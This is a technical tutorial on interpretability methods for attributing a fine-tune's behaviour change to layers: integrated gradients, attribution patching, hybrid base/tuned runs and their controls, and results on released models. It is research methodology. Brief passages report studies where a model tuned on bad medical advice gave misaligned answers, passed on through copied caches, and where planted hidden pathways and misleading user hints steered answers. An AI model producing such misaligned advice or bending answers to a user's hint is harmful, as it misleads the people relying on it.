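In the two-layer network, the estimates for layers 1 and 2 are 3 and 0 at the base model, and 9 and 2 at the tuned model. Layer 2's increase is entirely interaction, because the outcome is linear in k. Layer 1's own change carries the stream past the threshold, which adds 3 to its estimate even with the old layer 2, and the larger k adds another 3. A gap between a layer's two estimates is a sign that at least one of them is poor, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from interaction and how much from the layer's own nonlinearity.

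### Integrate along the line between the models

Integrated gradients replace the slope at one end with the average slope along the straight line from the base weights to the tuned weights:

IG_l = ∫₀¹ Δθ_l · ∂Y/∂θ_l dt, with the gradient taken at θ^B + tΔθ

Each point on the line is a model in which every weight in every layer has covered the same fraction t of its change. The layers' contributions sum to the total effect because, by the chain rule, their slopes sum to dY/dt, and integrating dY/dt from 0 to 1 gives the tuned outcome minus the base outcome.

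For the two-layer network, a = 3t and k = 1 + t, and the stream passes the threshold at t = 1/3:

layer 1: 3 · [1 + ∫_{1/3}^{1} (1 + t) dt] = 19/3 ≈ 6.33

layer 2: ∫_{1/3}^{1} (3t − 1) dt = 2/3 ≈ 0.67

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the base model | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gradient at the tuned model | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Gradient halfway between them | 7.5 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 6.33 | 0.67 | 7 |
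| Shapley values | 6 | 1 | 7 |

In a real model, one averages the gradient over a limited number of points. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), which integrates over activations, recommends using the midpoints of equal steps because, with T steps along a smooth path, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T² for midpoints but only 1/T for the ends of the steps. In the two-layer network, ten midpoints give 6.47 and 0.67. Their sum is 7.13, which exceeds the true total, found by running the two models, by a remaining numerical error of 0.13.

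Integrated gradients equal Shapley values when the outcome is linear in each s_l separately. Each interaction w(T) then contributes w(T) times the product of the s_l in T. When every s_l equals t, the derivative of this term with respect to any one s_l in T is w(T) · t^(|T|−1). Integrating from t = 0 to 1 gives w(T)/|T|, the same equal share that Shapley values assign. The linear toy model meets the condition, and both methods give 4.5 and 2.5. The two-layer network does not meet it because of its threshold.

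The result also depends on the path between the original and tuned weights. Moving layer 1 all the way to its tuned weights before moving layer 2 gives the first-to-last credits of 5 and 2, and the opposite order gives 7 and 0. A straight line treats the layers alike, but training didn't follow it, and the models along it may behave unlike either endpoint. For example, the two models that use opposite signs internally both output 1, but the model halfway between them outputs 0. Since integration already requires a forward pass at every point, one should plot the outcome along the line and distrust the contributions if it dips or jumps.

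### Second-order terms

A second-order expansion adds

½ Σ_l ∂²Y/∂s_l² + Σ_{i<j} ∂²Y/∂s_i ∂s_j

The first sum corrects for each layer's own curvature. The second estimates the pairwise interactions by assuming that the mixed derivative stays at its base value. Khemais integrates this derivative to get the exact interaction.

A model with billions of weights has too many second derivatives to store, but software can multiply the matrix that contains them by a chosen vector. Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that one such product takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass, and that the cross terms among n components would take on the order of n² products. Layers need fewer, because one product with layer i's weight change gives that layer's cross terms with every other layer. A 32-layer model therefore needs 32 products for its 496 pairs. This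 doesn't take dramatically less compute than swapping the pairs exactly, so second-order terms are more useful for smaller components.

A single Hessian-vector product with the whole weight change gives each layer's own curvature term plus its mixed terms with all the other layers. Adding half of each layer's total to its first-order estimate splits each pairwise term equally between the two layers involved. In the linear toy model, the results are 4.5 and 2.5. In the two-layer network, the correction is zero because the stream is below the threshold at the base model, so every second derivative there is zero.

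### How well the estimates match exact swaps

For weights, the most direct test comes from Sun and colleagues, who compared the first-order score with exact Weight Patching. They checked how many of the top-ranked components the two methods had in common. The figures are averages over six instruction-following tasks:

| Model | Shared among top 20 heads | Shared among top 1,000 neurons | Time for all neurons, exact | Time for all neurons, gradient |
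|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 66.0% | 80.1% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama, 8 billion | 67.5% | 53.3% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama, 13 billion | 66.0% | 49.0% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

The gradient is a useful filter, because random choice would match only a few percent of the top heads and far fewer of the top neurons. It still missed about a third of the top heads and, in the largest model, half of the top neurons. The test covered only which components ranked highest, not the size of their effects.

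Gradient estimates are probably less accurate for whole layers. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, attribution patching worked well for the outputs of heads and most layers but badly for the first MLP and the whole residual stream. One reason is that lengthening a vector doesn't change its normalized version. The gradient therefore assigns no effect to a change that points along the residual stream vector, even if a large change in that direction would outweigh everything else once other components respond. Nanda suggests treating the normalization scale as a constant. Kramár and colleagues also doubt that the method is accurate for full layers and suggest exact patching there.

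Attribution patching can miss important components for two reasons. First, an attention weight near 0 or 1 barely responds to a small change in its inputs, so the gradient is close to zero even if the full change would redirect the attention. An improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from there on. Second, later layers can cancel most of a layer's direct effect. If a layer directly adds 5 logits and later layers remove 4, the true effect is 1, but a gradient that overstates the removal by a quarter gives 0. AtP\* therefore blocks the gradient through each later layer in turn and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the leading components with less compute than the alternatives tested, and AtP\* usually improved on it.

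Zhang and Wang measured the errors on 14 combinations of model and task. They report the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The second-order methods add curvature either once or at five points along the path.

| Model and task | First order | Second order, one step | Second order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
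|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling a fact | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |

A single correction can overshoot, as it did in Pythia-410M, and on factual recall no method came close to the exact values. Most of the error came from how later layers respond, not from the patched component's own nonlinearity. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect more than fourfold. These experiments changed the prompt (in the factual task, by inserting a random token). A light fine-tune may change the activations less, which would make a linear estimate more accurate, but that needs checking for each pair of models.

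Gradient estimates that agree well with exact patching effects in one model may not do so in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching estimates with exact effects in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the correlation was 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted a larger positive effect for changing the instruction's direction than for any other type of change, but the exact effect was negative.

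Taking the gradient at a different point can improve the estimate. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that gradients taken halfway between two states closely approximated the exact effect of replacing the whole state at the readout. When each pair of states was used in both directions, the usual estimate's error was about twice as large as the midpoint estimate's and had the opposite sign.

### Screen, confirm and sample

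For 32 whole layers and a modest set of prompts, running all the swaps is better than using gradients. For heads, neurons or very many prompts, the following procedure combines gradient estimates with exact swaps. The numbers are for 32 layers to keep the example small.

1. Run both models on every prompt and record the total effect.
2. Compute each layer's estimate at the base model and at the tuned model, and rank the layers by the larger absolute value. Ranking by the base estimate alone would put layer 2 of the two-layer network at zero.
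3. Swap the top 8 layers exactly, both into the base model and out of the tuned model.
4. Divide the other 24 into four groups of six by rank, draw two layers at random from each group, and swap those exactly too.
5. If any sampled layer has an effect comparable to the leading ones, extend the exact swaps to more layers, or to all of them.

The sample in step 4 shows whether the estimates are generally too low, but it can easily overlook a single layer whose effect was badly underestimated. One such layer among the 24 has only a 1 in 3 chance of being drawn. If there are three, each in a different group, the chance of drawing at least one is about 70%. For large numbers of components, Kramár and colleagues offer a stronger check, which is to patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and compare the average outcome with and without each one. If interactions are small, this gives an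 upper limit on the effects the screening could have missed.

The sampled layers can also improve the estimates for unmeasured layers. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They measured a sample of components from all ranks and added its median error to the estimate for every unmeasured component. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check more top-ranked neurons. Basing the correction on the top-ranked neurons' errors made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings, because those neurons were not typical of the rest.

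## Test whether the hybrid runs can be trusted

A hybrid run returns a number even if the code mixed the wrong activations or the late layers received a state they cannot use. Zhou measured an average interaction of 1.680 logits in five released pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, then ran controls to check whether such errors could explain it. The same controls can be used in any comparison of two checkpoints, though each rules out fewer errors than one might hope.

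### Does the code build the intended hybrid?

The simplest control is to write a model's own boundary state back into it. In Zhou's runs, this reproduced the normal logits exactly, which rules out faults such as writing the state to the wrong layer or rounding it on the way. The control cannot detect keys and values left in the attention cache by another model's run, because both of its runs use the same model and text, so any leftover values are correct.

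Such leftovers can change behavior a great deal. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three models on 12 tasks, then had one checkpoint, base or tuned, generate answers using the other's cached keys and values. Copying the cache of a model tuned to answer in German was largely enough to make the base model answer in German. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model gave none on its own, but with the tuned model's cache it gave them 4.8% of the time. Skills such as extracting records as JSON mostly did not transfer, so a wrong cache may distort one behavior and leave another almost unchanged.

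In a four-run experiment, keys and values left over from the tuned run would move the hybrid run's outcome, Y(U_B, L_D), toward the tuned model's. The pure direct effect would then look too large and the interaction too small, so Zhou discards the cache.

Two tests can reveal a stale cache or a forgotten token position. The first is to run a single model on two prompts with the same number of tokens and copy the whole residual stream after some layer from the second run into the first. *Whose Effect Is It?* proves that if the copy covers every position, the outcome must exactly equal the second prompt's. The second test is to save a checkpoint with the first 19 layers of one model and the remaining layers of the other, and run it normally. Its logits should match the patched run's up to rounding.

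A change in the readout can also be mistaken for a change in the layers. If it is, the interaction will depend on which model's readout the analyst applies to the four final states. Zhou's average interaction was 1.680 logits with the tuned readout and 1.704 with the base one, so the readout is not the source of the interaction. Laubrock checked the two ends of his sweep, exchanging only the embedding in some hybrids and everything except the readout in others. In 15 of 16 cases, the hybrid's score was within 0.05 of the score of the checkpoint that supplied the layers.

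### The same information in different directions

Two models may encode the same fact along different directions of the residual stream, which can distort the hybrid runs. In the earlier pair of toy models with opposite internal signs, both models output 1 but both hybrids output −1, so the interaction is +4. If we multiply the state by −1 whenever it passes from one model to the other, all four runs output 1 and the interaction disappears.

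For real states, Zhou used a method called Procrustes alignment. After subtracting the averages, it finds the rotation or reflection R that brings the two models' states as close together as possible:

minimize Σ ‖R·u_B − u_D‖² over all R that preserve lengths and angles

The sum is over the prompts used to fit R. Zhou fitted R on half of each pair's prompts and measured the interaction on the other half. The interaction was 1.609 logits without alignment and 1.615 with it. If a rotation of the whole space had caused the interaction, alignment would have removed most of it.

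Alignment could still miss a more limited mismatch, because a rotation cannot undo stretching or a change of encoding that affects only some kinds of prompt. A rotation of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream also has more than eight million free parameters, so a few hundred prompts probably determine it well only in the directions where the states vary most. If a request for JSON is encoded in a direction along which the prompts rarely vary, R may leave it misaligned.

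A more flexible map is not necessarily better. According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), maps trained to make the joined network perform well can succeed by producing states far from any the receiving network normally has. It is therefore safer to fit the map only to the networks' states, not to the joined network's performance.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that a joined network can work even when the two representations differ. An interaction near zero therefore does not show that the two upstream states carry the same information.

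### States the late layers never met

Even when the code is correct and the directions match, a hybrid run can be unreliable because it gives the tuned late layers the base model's state, which they never receive in normal use. Warning signs include incoherent text, low probability on every sensible answer, and an outcome outside the range of the two original models.

Laubrock found the last two signs in the model Apertus, though its hybrids still predicted ordinary text well. When judging whether a person or an AI had written a text, the base model had a sensitivity score of +0.43 (zero means chance) and the fine-tuned model had a score of −0.04. A hybrid whose first eight layers came from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the base model scored −0.50. It gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of 39%, compared with 68% for the base model and 83% for the fine-tuned one.

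Laubrock tested whether joining the models was itself harmful by running the same kind of hybrid on judging whether factual statements are true, a task that fine-tuning had barely affected. None of 14 Apertus hybrids fell reliably outside the range of the two originals, compared with 6 of 18 on the authorship task. This rules out a general breakdown. But both originals did well on the factual task and were near chance on authorship, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. Laubrock notes that the right control would have been another near-chance task that fine-tuning had not affected, but he did not run one.

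An outcome outside the range also doesn't prove there is a fault. Suppose the tuned early layers add 3 logits and the tuned late layers subtract 2, regardless of their input. If the base outcome is 0, the tuned outcome is 1 and the hybrids give 3 and −2. Both hybrids are outside the range, even though the interaction between the early and late layers is 0.

### The dispute over unnatural states

Researchers disagree about how much we can learn from an intervention that puts a network into a state normal inputs never produce. The dispute began with patches that replace only one direction of an activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can produce the expected answer by a route the model does not normally use. In their toy example, a network copies its input x to its output through three hidden units with the values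 x, 0 and x. The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries x to the output, because the first is disconnected from the output and the second, which could affect the output, is dormant (it stays at 0).

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in its hidden values from 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The network appears to store its input along this direction, although the third unit never changed. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They found a similar direction in GPT-2, inside an MLP layer that earlier work had judged almost irrelevant to choosing a name.

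Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The test for an illusion removes the part of the direction that the output weights map to zero, then checks whether the patch still works. When Wu and colleagues applied it to the third unit alone, which everyone accepts as the right answer, the output fell from 5 to 1.8, so the test would also classify the correct direction as an illusion. They also consider the evidence from real models weak. The learned directions in GPT-2's MLP layers produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, and in a factual-recall experiment each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts.

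The objection to the test seems right, but it doesn't rule out the problem shown in the toy example, where a patch succeeds without changing the unit that produces the behavior. A hybrid that replaces the whole state at every position is less prone to this problem because it keeps no part of the old state to combine with the new one, and nobody searched for a direction with a large effect. Patching a single layer's output, however, does combine a vector from one model with the residual stream of the other.

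*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the question to interventions in general. Suppose a network's normal states fill a disk of radius r centered at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disk even though both original states are normal. The paper calls such a divergence harmless if it does not affect what later layers compute, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that is inactive in normal runs or introduces a change that affects the answer only in another context.

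In one of Grant and colleagues' small networks, adding the average difference between two classes to a class-B state changed the answer to A, in one case only by activating a unit that no natural input activates. With a different context value, the same patch made the network answer C. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the patched states diverge and repeating the intervention in varied contexts. They offer no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless, partly because the harm depends on the claim. An unusual pathway would undermine a claim about how the tuned model produces its own answers, but it doesn't matter to an engineer who plans to deploy the hybrid, provided the hybrid behaves well.

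Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested ways to detect interventions that succeed through the wrong pathway. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions had succeeded through them. On a pronoun task, two common measures of a patched state's distance from natural ones did worse than chance at spotting these false successes, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

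A test of the later layers did better. It limits each later neuron to its range in normal runs with the same answer and measures how much of the answer's margin disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed neurons out of range. In the three larger models, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 when each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural.

In unmodified models, no successful whole-state patch depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. This is reassuring, but the same threshold detected at most 2.6% of the planted in-range cases, and the patches came from other prompts rather than other checkpoints. One could adapt the test to Y(U_B, L_D) by taking each late neuron's range from the tuned model's normal runs.

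### Cooperation or incompatibility

Rearranging the interaction shows why a large value is ambiguous:

interaction = [Y(U_B, L_B) + Y(U_D, L_D)] − [Y(U_B, L_D) + Y(U_D, L_B)]

The interaction is the two original models' outcomes minus the two hybrids' outcomes. Anything that lowers the hybrids' outcomes raises it, whether the cause is missing information or a poor fit between the halves.

The two halves of the model cooperate if the tuned early layers supply something the base state lacks and the tuned late layers use it. They are incompatible if the base state already contains the information but the tuned late layers can no longer read it. Either case can produce the pattern in which each half is necessary, with outcomes of −5, −5, −5 and +4 logits and an interaction of 9.

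General breakage can be hard to see in the margin. If the hybrids are so disturbed that they favor neither "The" nor the brace, their margins are about 0 and the interaction is only about −5 + 4 − 0 − 0 = −1. The damage is easier to see on a measure where both original models do well. If each original model writes grammatical sentences 95% of the time and each hybrid 40%, the interaction is 190 − 80 = 110 percentage points. It is therefore worth running the four combinations on an ability that fine-tuning did not change.

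Zhou's data show some sign that the hybrid runs are disturbed. Putting the tuned late stack after the base state changed the top-ranked token in 48.6% of cases, but the tuned model's token came first in only 22.3%. In the other 26.3%, the new top token was probably, in most cases, one that neither model had ranked first. Some of these tokens may be sensible alternatives, which one could check by reading them.

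Signed permutations test for the effect of disturbance more directly. They shuffle a vector's entries and flip some signs, which preserves its length but scrambles its direction. In Zhou's control, they produced an interaction with 0.31 of the original magnitude. A change of the same size therefore isn't enough to reproduce the full interaction, though disturbance alone might account for part of it. The control cannot rule out a mismatch in a specific direction, because scrambling destroys that direction too.

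A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on internal states, can test for missing information. One would train a probe on the base model's boundary states to recognize requests for JSON, then apply it to the tuned model's states, and repeat this in the other direction:

- If a probe works only when trained and tested on the tuned states, the base state probably lacks the information, which supports cooperation.
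- If each model's own probe works but neither transfers, the models encode the request differently.
- If the probes transfer, a mismatch in that feature is unlikely.

Laubrock used this kind of probe transfer, standardizing each checkpoint's states separately. His main results also show a limitation of probing, since his probes found information about authorship that the models did not use in their answers.

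Another test would feed one tuned model's state into the late layers of a second model, fine-tuned identically except for the random seed. If the behavior persists, the late layers depend on something that either training run supplies. If it disappears, they depend on an encoding specific to their own run. Zhou trained three seeds per condition, so this test would need no new training.

Researchers sometimes infer incompatibility between layers too quickly. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) joined pretrained layers to layers from early checkpoints of three speech-recognition models. The models' error rates had risen sharply within the first few updates and then recovered. Hybrids made from checkpoints near the peak had very uneven error rates depending on where the layers were joined, while those from step 10 generally had smoother ones. They interpret this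 as incompatibility that further training repaired. But the tuned checkpoint recognized speech badly near the peak, so a hybrid could fail merely because it contained bad layers. A hybrid that does worse than both original models would be better evidence of incompatibility.

The size of the interaction doesn't settle the question either. When the later weights are the same in all four runs, the bound from Vaidyanathan and colleagues grows with the distance between the states, so a heavier fine-tune may produce a larger interaction without any special coordination between layers. On present evidence, Zhou's 1.68 logits show that the late change depends on the upstream state. Coding faults and a global rotation are unlikely causes, but a mismatch confined to the relevant features is still possible.

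### Choices that could create the result

An interaction can also reflect where the analyst cut the model or which tokens she scored. Zhou varied both:

| Check | Interaction | What it excludes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries from 40% depth to the final block | 1.667 at 40%, 1.795 at 50%, 0.340 at the final block | One lucky boundary | A mismatch present at every depth |
| Random later disagreements instead of the first | 56% of the original | An effect confined to the first disagreement | Little or no effect where the models agree |
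| The same two tokens, scored before the models disagree | 3% of the original | A general preference for one of the tokens | Selection of unusual positions |
| Text written by the tuned model or by the base model | 1.51 and 1.49 | Dependence on one shared text | Different behavior in real chats |

All five model pairs had a positive interaction at every boundary. Results at neighboring boundaries are not independent confirmations, because those boundaries divide the layers in nearly the same way. The interaction declines toward the last boundaries, as expected, because the final block contains only a small part of the late change.

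As a further check, Zhou scored fixed continuations on four fine-tuned versions of Llama and found an interaction of 2.71 logits over eight tokens. The interaction was still 0.87 logits with shuffled continuations, so about a third of the original 2.71 may not depend on the particular continuation.

Choosing the boundary and the outcome measure beforehand prevents the analyst from picking the most impressive result. Zhou set the boundary at about 60% of depth before the combined analysis. Choosing the best boundary afterwards would have raised the average only slightly, from 1.692 to 1.795 logits, but the increase could be large in noisier data.

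Zhou changed the outcome measure in an experiment with English and coded requests. The original measure compared each target token's logit with that of the base model's top alternative for the same prompt, but the alternatives for the two kinds of request matched in only 2 of 468 pairs. Zhou switched to a shared alternative before pooling the results and disclosed the change. Scoring the target's logit alone requires no alternative. On Qwen3-4B, this reduced the estimated difference between the two kinds of training from 5.56 to 2.15 logits, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

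### Which units to resample

A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, should resample whole prompts because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Loos and Eberle did this with 20 sampled answers per prompt. Zhou's 468 test cases came from 117 source prompts, each in four formats. If the four versions always gave the same result, treating them as independent would make the standard error half as large as it should be.

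Resampling prompts is enough for a claim about two particular checkpoints, but a claim about a training method needs several training runs, with each seed treated as one observation. On Qwen3-4B, coded requests raised the interaction by 3.05, 9.50 and 4.13 logits in three seeds. Zhou resampled both seeds and prompts and obtained a 95% interval from 3.07 to 9.47. This is almost exactly the range of the three values, because a bootstrap with so few seeds can hardly extend beyond them. A conventional t-interval on the same three values runs from −3.0 to 14.1. The consistent direction is stronger evidence, since the interaction increased in all six runs on two base models. If there were no effect, all six runs would have the same sign by chance in 1 of 32 experiments.

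The model family is the unit of analysis for a claim about models in general. Laubrock had 18 comparisons from six families, and his main test used the six family averages. That test gave p = 0.012, while an analysis that treated more of the comparisons as independent gave p = 0.003.

Random controls also need to be repeated. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), disabling one random set of attention heads in Pythia 1B raised the measured score from 4% to 36%, but the average score over eight other sets was 8%. A single random permutation or direction can be just as unrepresentative. The four runs should also use the same hardware and numerical precision, since Laubrock found differences of up to 0.10 nats per item between two kinds of graphics card.

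### What to report

- The prompts, boundary and outcome, with a note of anything chosen or changed after seeing results.
- All four outcomes and their spread across prompts, with the two tokens' logits listed separately.
- The largest logit error when a model receives its own state, and the result of a test that can expose a stale cache.
- The interaction at neighboring boundaries, with each model's readout, and after an alignment fitted on other prompts.
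- For each hybrid, the quality of its text, its probability on the scored answers, and its performance on a task that fine-tuning left alone.
- Evidence on whether the base state contains the information that the tuned late layers need, if the claim is that the layers cooperate.
- The numbers of prompts, training seeds and random controls, and the unit of resampling.

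## Read what measured fine-tunes have shown

Fine-tunes of the same base model can differ widely in how much their late layers depend on their early ones. Zhou compared Llama-3.1-8B with seven publicly released descendants, always placing the boundary between early and late layers after the first 19 of 32. All seven received the same 1,400 prompts, which included factual questions, reasoning problems, formatting requests and conversation. Zhou measured the logit difference at the first token on which the base model and the descendant disagreed.

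| Tuned model | Main training | Interaction (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | worked mathematics solutions | −0.54 |
| Tulu SFT | example answers to imitate | +0.46 |
| R1-Distill | reasoning text from a larger model | +1.39 |
| Meta Instruct | Meta's own instruction tuning | +1.57 |
| Hermes-3 | general instructions | +1.65 |
| Tulu DPO | Tulu SFT plus training on preferred answers | +1.73 |
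| Tulu Final | Tulu DPO plus reinforcement learning | +2.20 |

The three Tulu models are successive checkpoints of one training run, and the interaction grew at each stage. The stages also used different data, so this doesn't show that preference training or reinforcement learning generally increases the interaction. The rows describe different tokens because each model first departs from the base model at its own position, so some of the spread may come from where the disagreements occur.

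OpenMath2 is the most surprising case because its late layers did learn something substantial. On mathematics prompts, replacing the base model's last 13 layers with OpenMath2's raised the margin by 3.43 logits when the base model's early layers supplied the input, and by 3.28 when OpenMath2's did. The interaction of −0.15 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so on these tokens OpenMath2's late layers work about equally well with either model's early layers.

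General instruction tuning gave a different result. In Zhou's five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the late stack's effect averaged 2.44 logits in its own model but 0.76 after the change of input, less than a third as much. The interaction ranged from 1.25 logits in Llama to 2.53 in Mistral. The same Llama pair has an interaction of 1.57 in the Meta Instruct row above. The main difference is that the five-pair comparison used 600 prompts about conversation, formatting and safety, so the choice of prompts alone can noticeably change the result.

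Further training doesn't always create a large interaction. Zhou also continued training the Llama base on ordinary text, with code in one run and biomedical text in another. The error in predicting new text from the same field fell by nearly 5% in both runs, but the interaction on the 1,400 prompts was −0.002 logits for the code model and +0.018 for the biomedical model. On biomedical prompts, the biomedical model's interaction rose to 0.28, so the dependence can be limited to the subject a model was trained on. These runs were far smaller than the training of the released models, which limits what they can rule out.

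Zhou's results give the pure direct effect (its own-weight effect), the total direct effect and the interaction for the late stack as a whole. The published figures don't include the pure indirect effect, so readers can't calculate what share of the total change comes from the late layers.

A margin at one token could also be irrelevant to whether the final answer is right. Zhou checked this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. At the first meaningful disagreement, Zhou forced the tuned model to write either its own token or the base model's, let it finish, and scored only the text that followed. Meta Instruct was right 74.9% of the time after its own token and 71.7% after the base model's. For Tulu Final, the figures were 80.9% and 78.4%. The choice of token therefore had a small effect on correctness. The test doesn't measure any layer's contribution to that effect, because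 the ordinary tuned model wrote the rest in both cases.

### The same answers, requested in two ways

Released models differ in too many ways to attribute a difference in interaction to one property of their training. Zhou avoided this problem by training pairs of models that differed only in the wording of the requests, with English for one model and invented codes for the other. Each problem appeared in four formats: a plain answer, a JSON object, an XML field and the answer spelled backward. Each model trained on 1,928 examples, and both models in a pair had the same problems, target responses, optimizer and number of updates. Zhou then measured the margin of the correct response's first token on new problems.

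| Base model | Training run | Interaction, English | Interaction, codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

The codes raised the interaction by an average of 5.56 logits on Qwen and 4.18 on Llama. All six differences are positive, but on each base model the largest is more than three times the smallest. Scoring the correct token without a comparison token cut the Qwen estimate by more than half but left the Llama estimate almost unchanged at 4.13.

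On Qwen, the English-trained models had small positive interactions and the code-trained models had large ones. On Llama, the English-trained models had strongly negative interactions, so their new late stacks helped much less after the tuned state than after the base state. Perhaps the tuned early layers had already made the right format likely with the old late stack, which left less for the new one to add. Training on codes made the interaction less negative, but it stayed below zero in two of the three runs. Across both base models, only four of the six code-trained models have a late stack that works better with its own model's early layers than with the base model's.

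Zhou suggests that routing explains the difference. When the request is in English, the base model's early layers already represent the requested format, and the tuned late layers can use that representation. The base model has never encountered the codes, so the tuned early layers must first interpret them, and the late layers depend on the result.

This would explain why the new late stack does poorly after the base state, but it doesn't show what the tuned early layers pass on. They seem to supply something that the old late layers can't fully use, such as a new signal or a partial translation that the new late layers complete. After the tuned state, installing the new late stack increased how often the correct token ranked first by 52.7 percentage points more with codes than with English on Qwen, and by 41.0 points more on Llama. If the early layers had fully translated each code into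 the base model's existing signal for that format, the old late stack could have used that signal, and the new one would have had little to add.

Training with the codes may also have had to change the model's behavior more, because a base model can often partly follow a request in English but cannot know what an invented code means. The weights changed by nearly the same amount in both kinds of training, but the outcome probably changed more with the codes. A larger total effect allows a larger interaction, and comparing the total effects would test this explanation. Zhou doesn't claim to have identified a circuit, and the experiment covers only two base models and one simple task.

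### Late MLPs and when a prediction settles

The outcome can be how late in the network a model settles on its next token, rather than a token's score. A second study, *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026), measures this by applying a readout after each layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there, then computing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in nats, between that prediction and the model's final one. In six pairs of checkpoints, the instruction-tuned model stayed farther from its final prediction until later in the network.

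To find the weights responsible, Zhou swapped MLPs between the two checkpoints in five of the pairs and left the attention layers in place. Each swap covered the early, middle or late layers, about 40% of the network, and Zhou measured the average distance over the last fifth of the layers. Putting the tuned model's late MLPs into the base model increased the distance by 0.34 nats, while the early ones changed it by −0.03 and the middle ones by −0.05. Putting the base model's late MLPs into the tuned model reduced the distance by 0.51 nats, compared with 0.10 for the early ones and 0.23 for the middle ones.

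These are weight swaps, so the first direction measures the late MLPs' own-weight effect and the second measures what the tuned model loses without their new weights. Subtracting one from the other gives their interaction with everything else that fine-tuning changed:

| Model | Added to base | Lost from tuned | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.609 | 0.822 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.491 | 1.015 | 0.524 |
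| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.310 | 0.291 | −0.019 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.115 | 0.273 | 0.158 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.181 | 0.142 | −0.039 |
| Average | 0.341 | 0.509 | 0.168 |

The subtraction is valid only if both models receive the same input, including any chat template. The swaps cannot isolate the inherited effect because moving an MLP always moves its new weights too.

A repeat of the experiment on 600 prompts weakened half of the result. Adding the late MLPs to the base model increased the distance by only 0.07 nats, with an interval that included zero. Removing them from the tuned model still reduced it by 0.63 nats, but removing a smaller group of earlier MLPs also reduced it by 0.38. The tuned models apparently need their late MLPs to settle as late as they do. It is less certain that those MLPs can cause the delay on their own, and earlier MLPs are also involved.

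The size of the late-layer change alone doesn't explain why it delays the prediction, even though layers near the readout strongly influence predictions. When Zhou replaced the true change in those layers with random changes of matched size, the distance increased by 0.003 nats, compared with 0.327 for the real weights. Neither this control nor the signed permutations can rule out a specific mismatch.

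Replacing the late MLPs in tuned Gemma with the base model's had an effect that users would notice. In blind comparisons, the intact tuned model beat the swapped version on 94.7% of 225 conversational prompts. Accuracy on 60 knowledge questions fell only from 51.7% to 48.3%, and swapping the early MLPs instead left the conversational score almost unchanged. Zhou chose Gemma because the late swaps had large effects there in both directions, so the effects may be smaller in other models.

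### Heads that change because their input changed

A component can be essential to a behavior even though its new weights contribute nothing. The clearest example is *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), which tested models on multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. In three instruction-tuned models, resetting the outputs of eight attention heads to their no-hint values reversed 69% to 92% of the answers the hint had changed.

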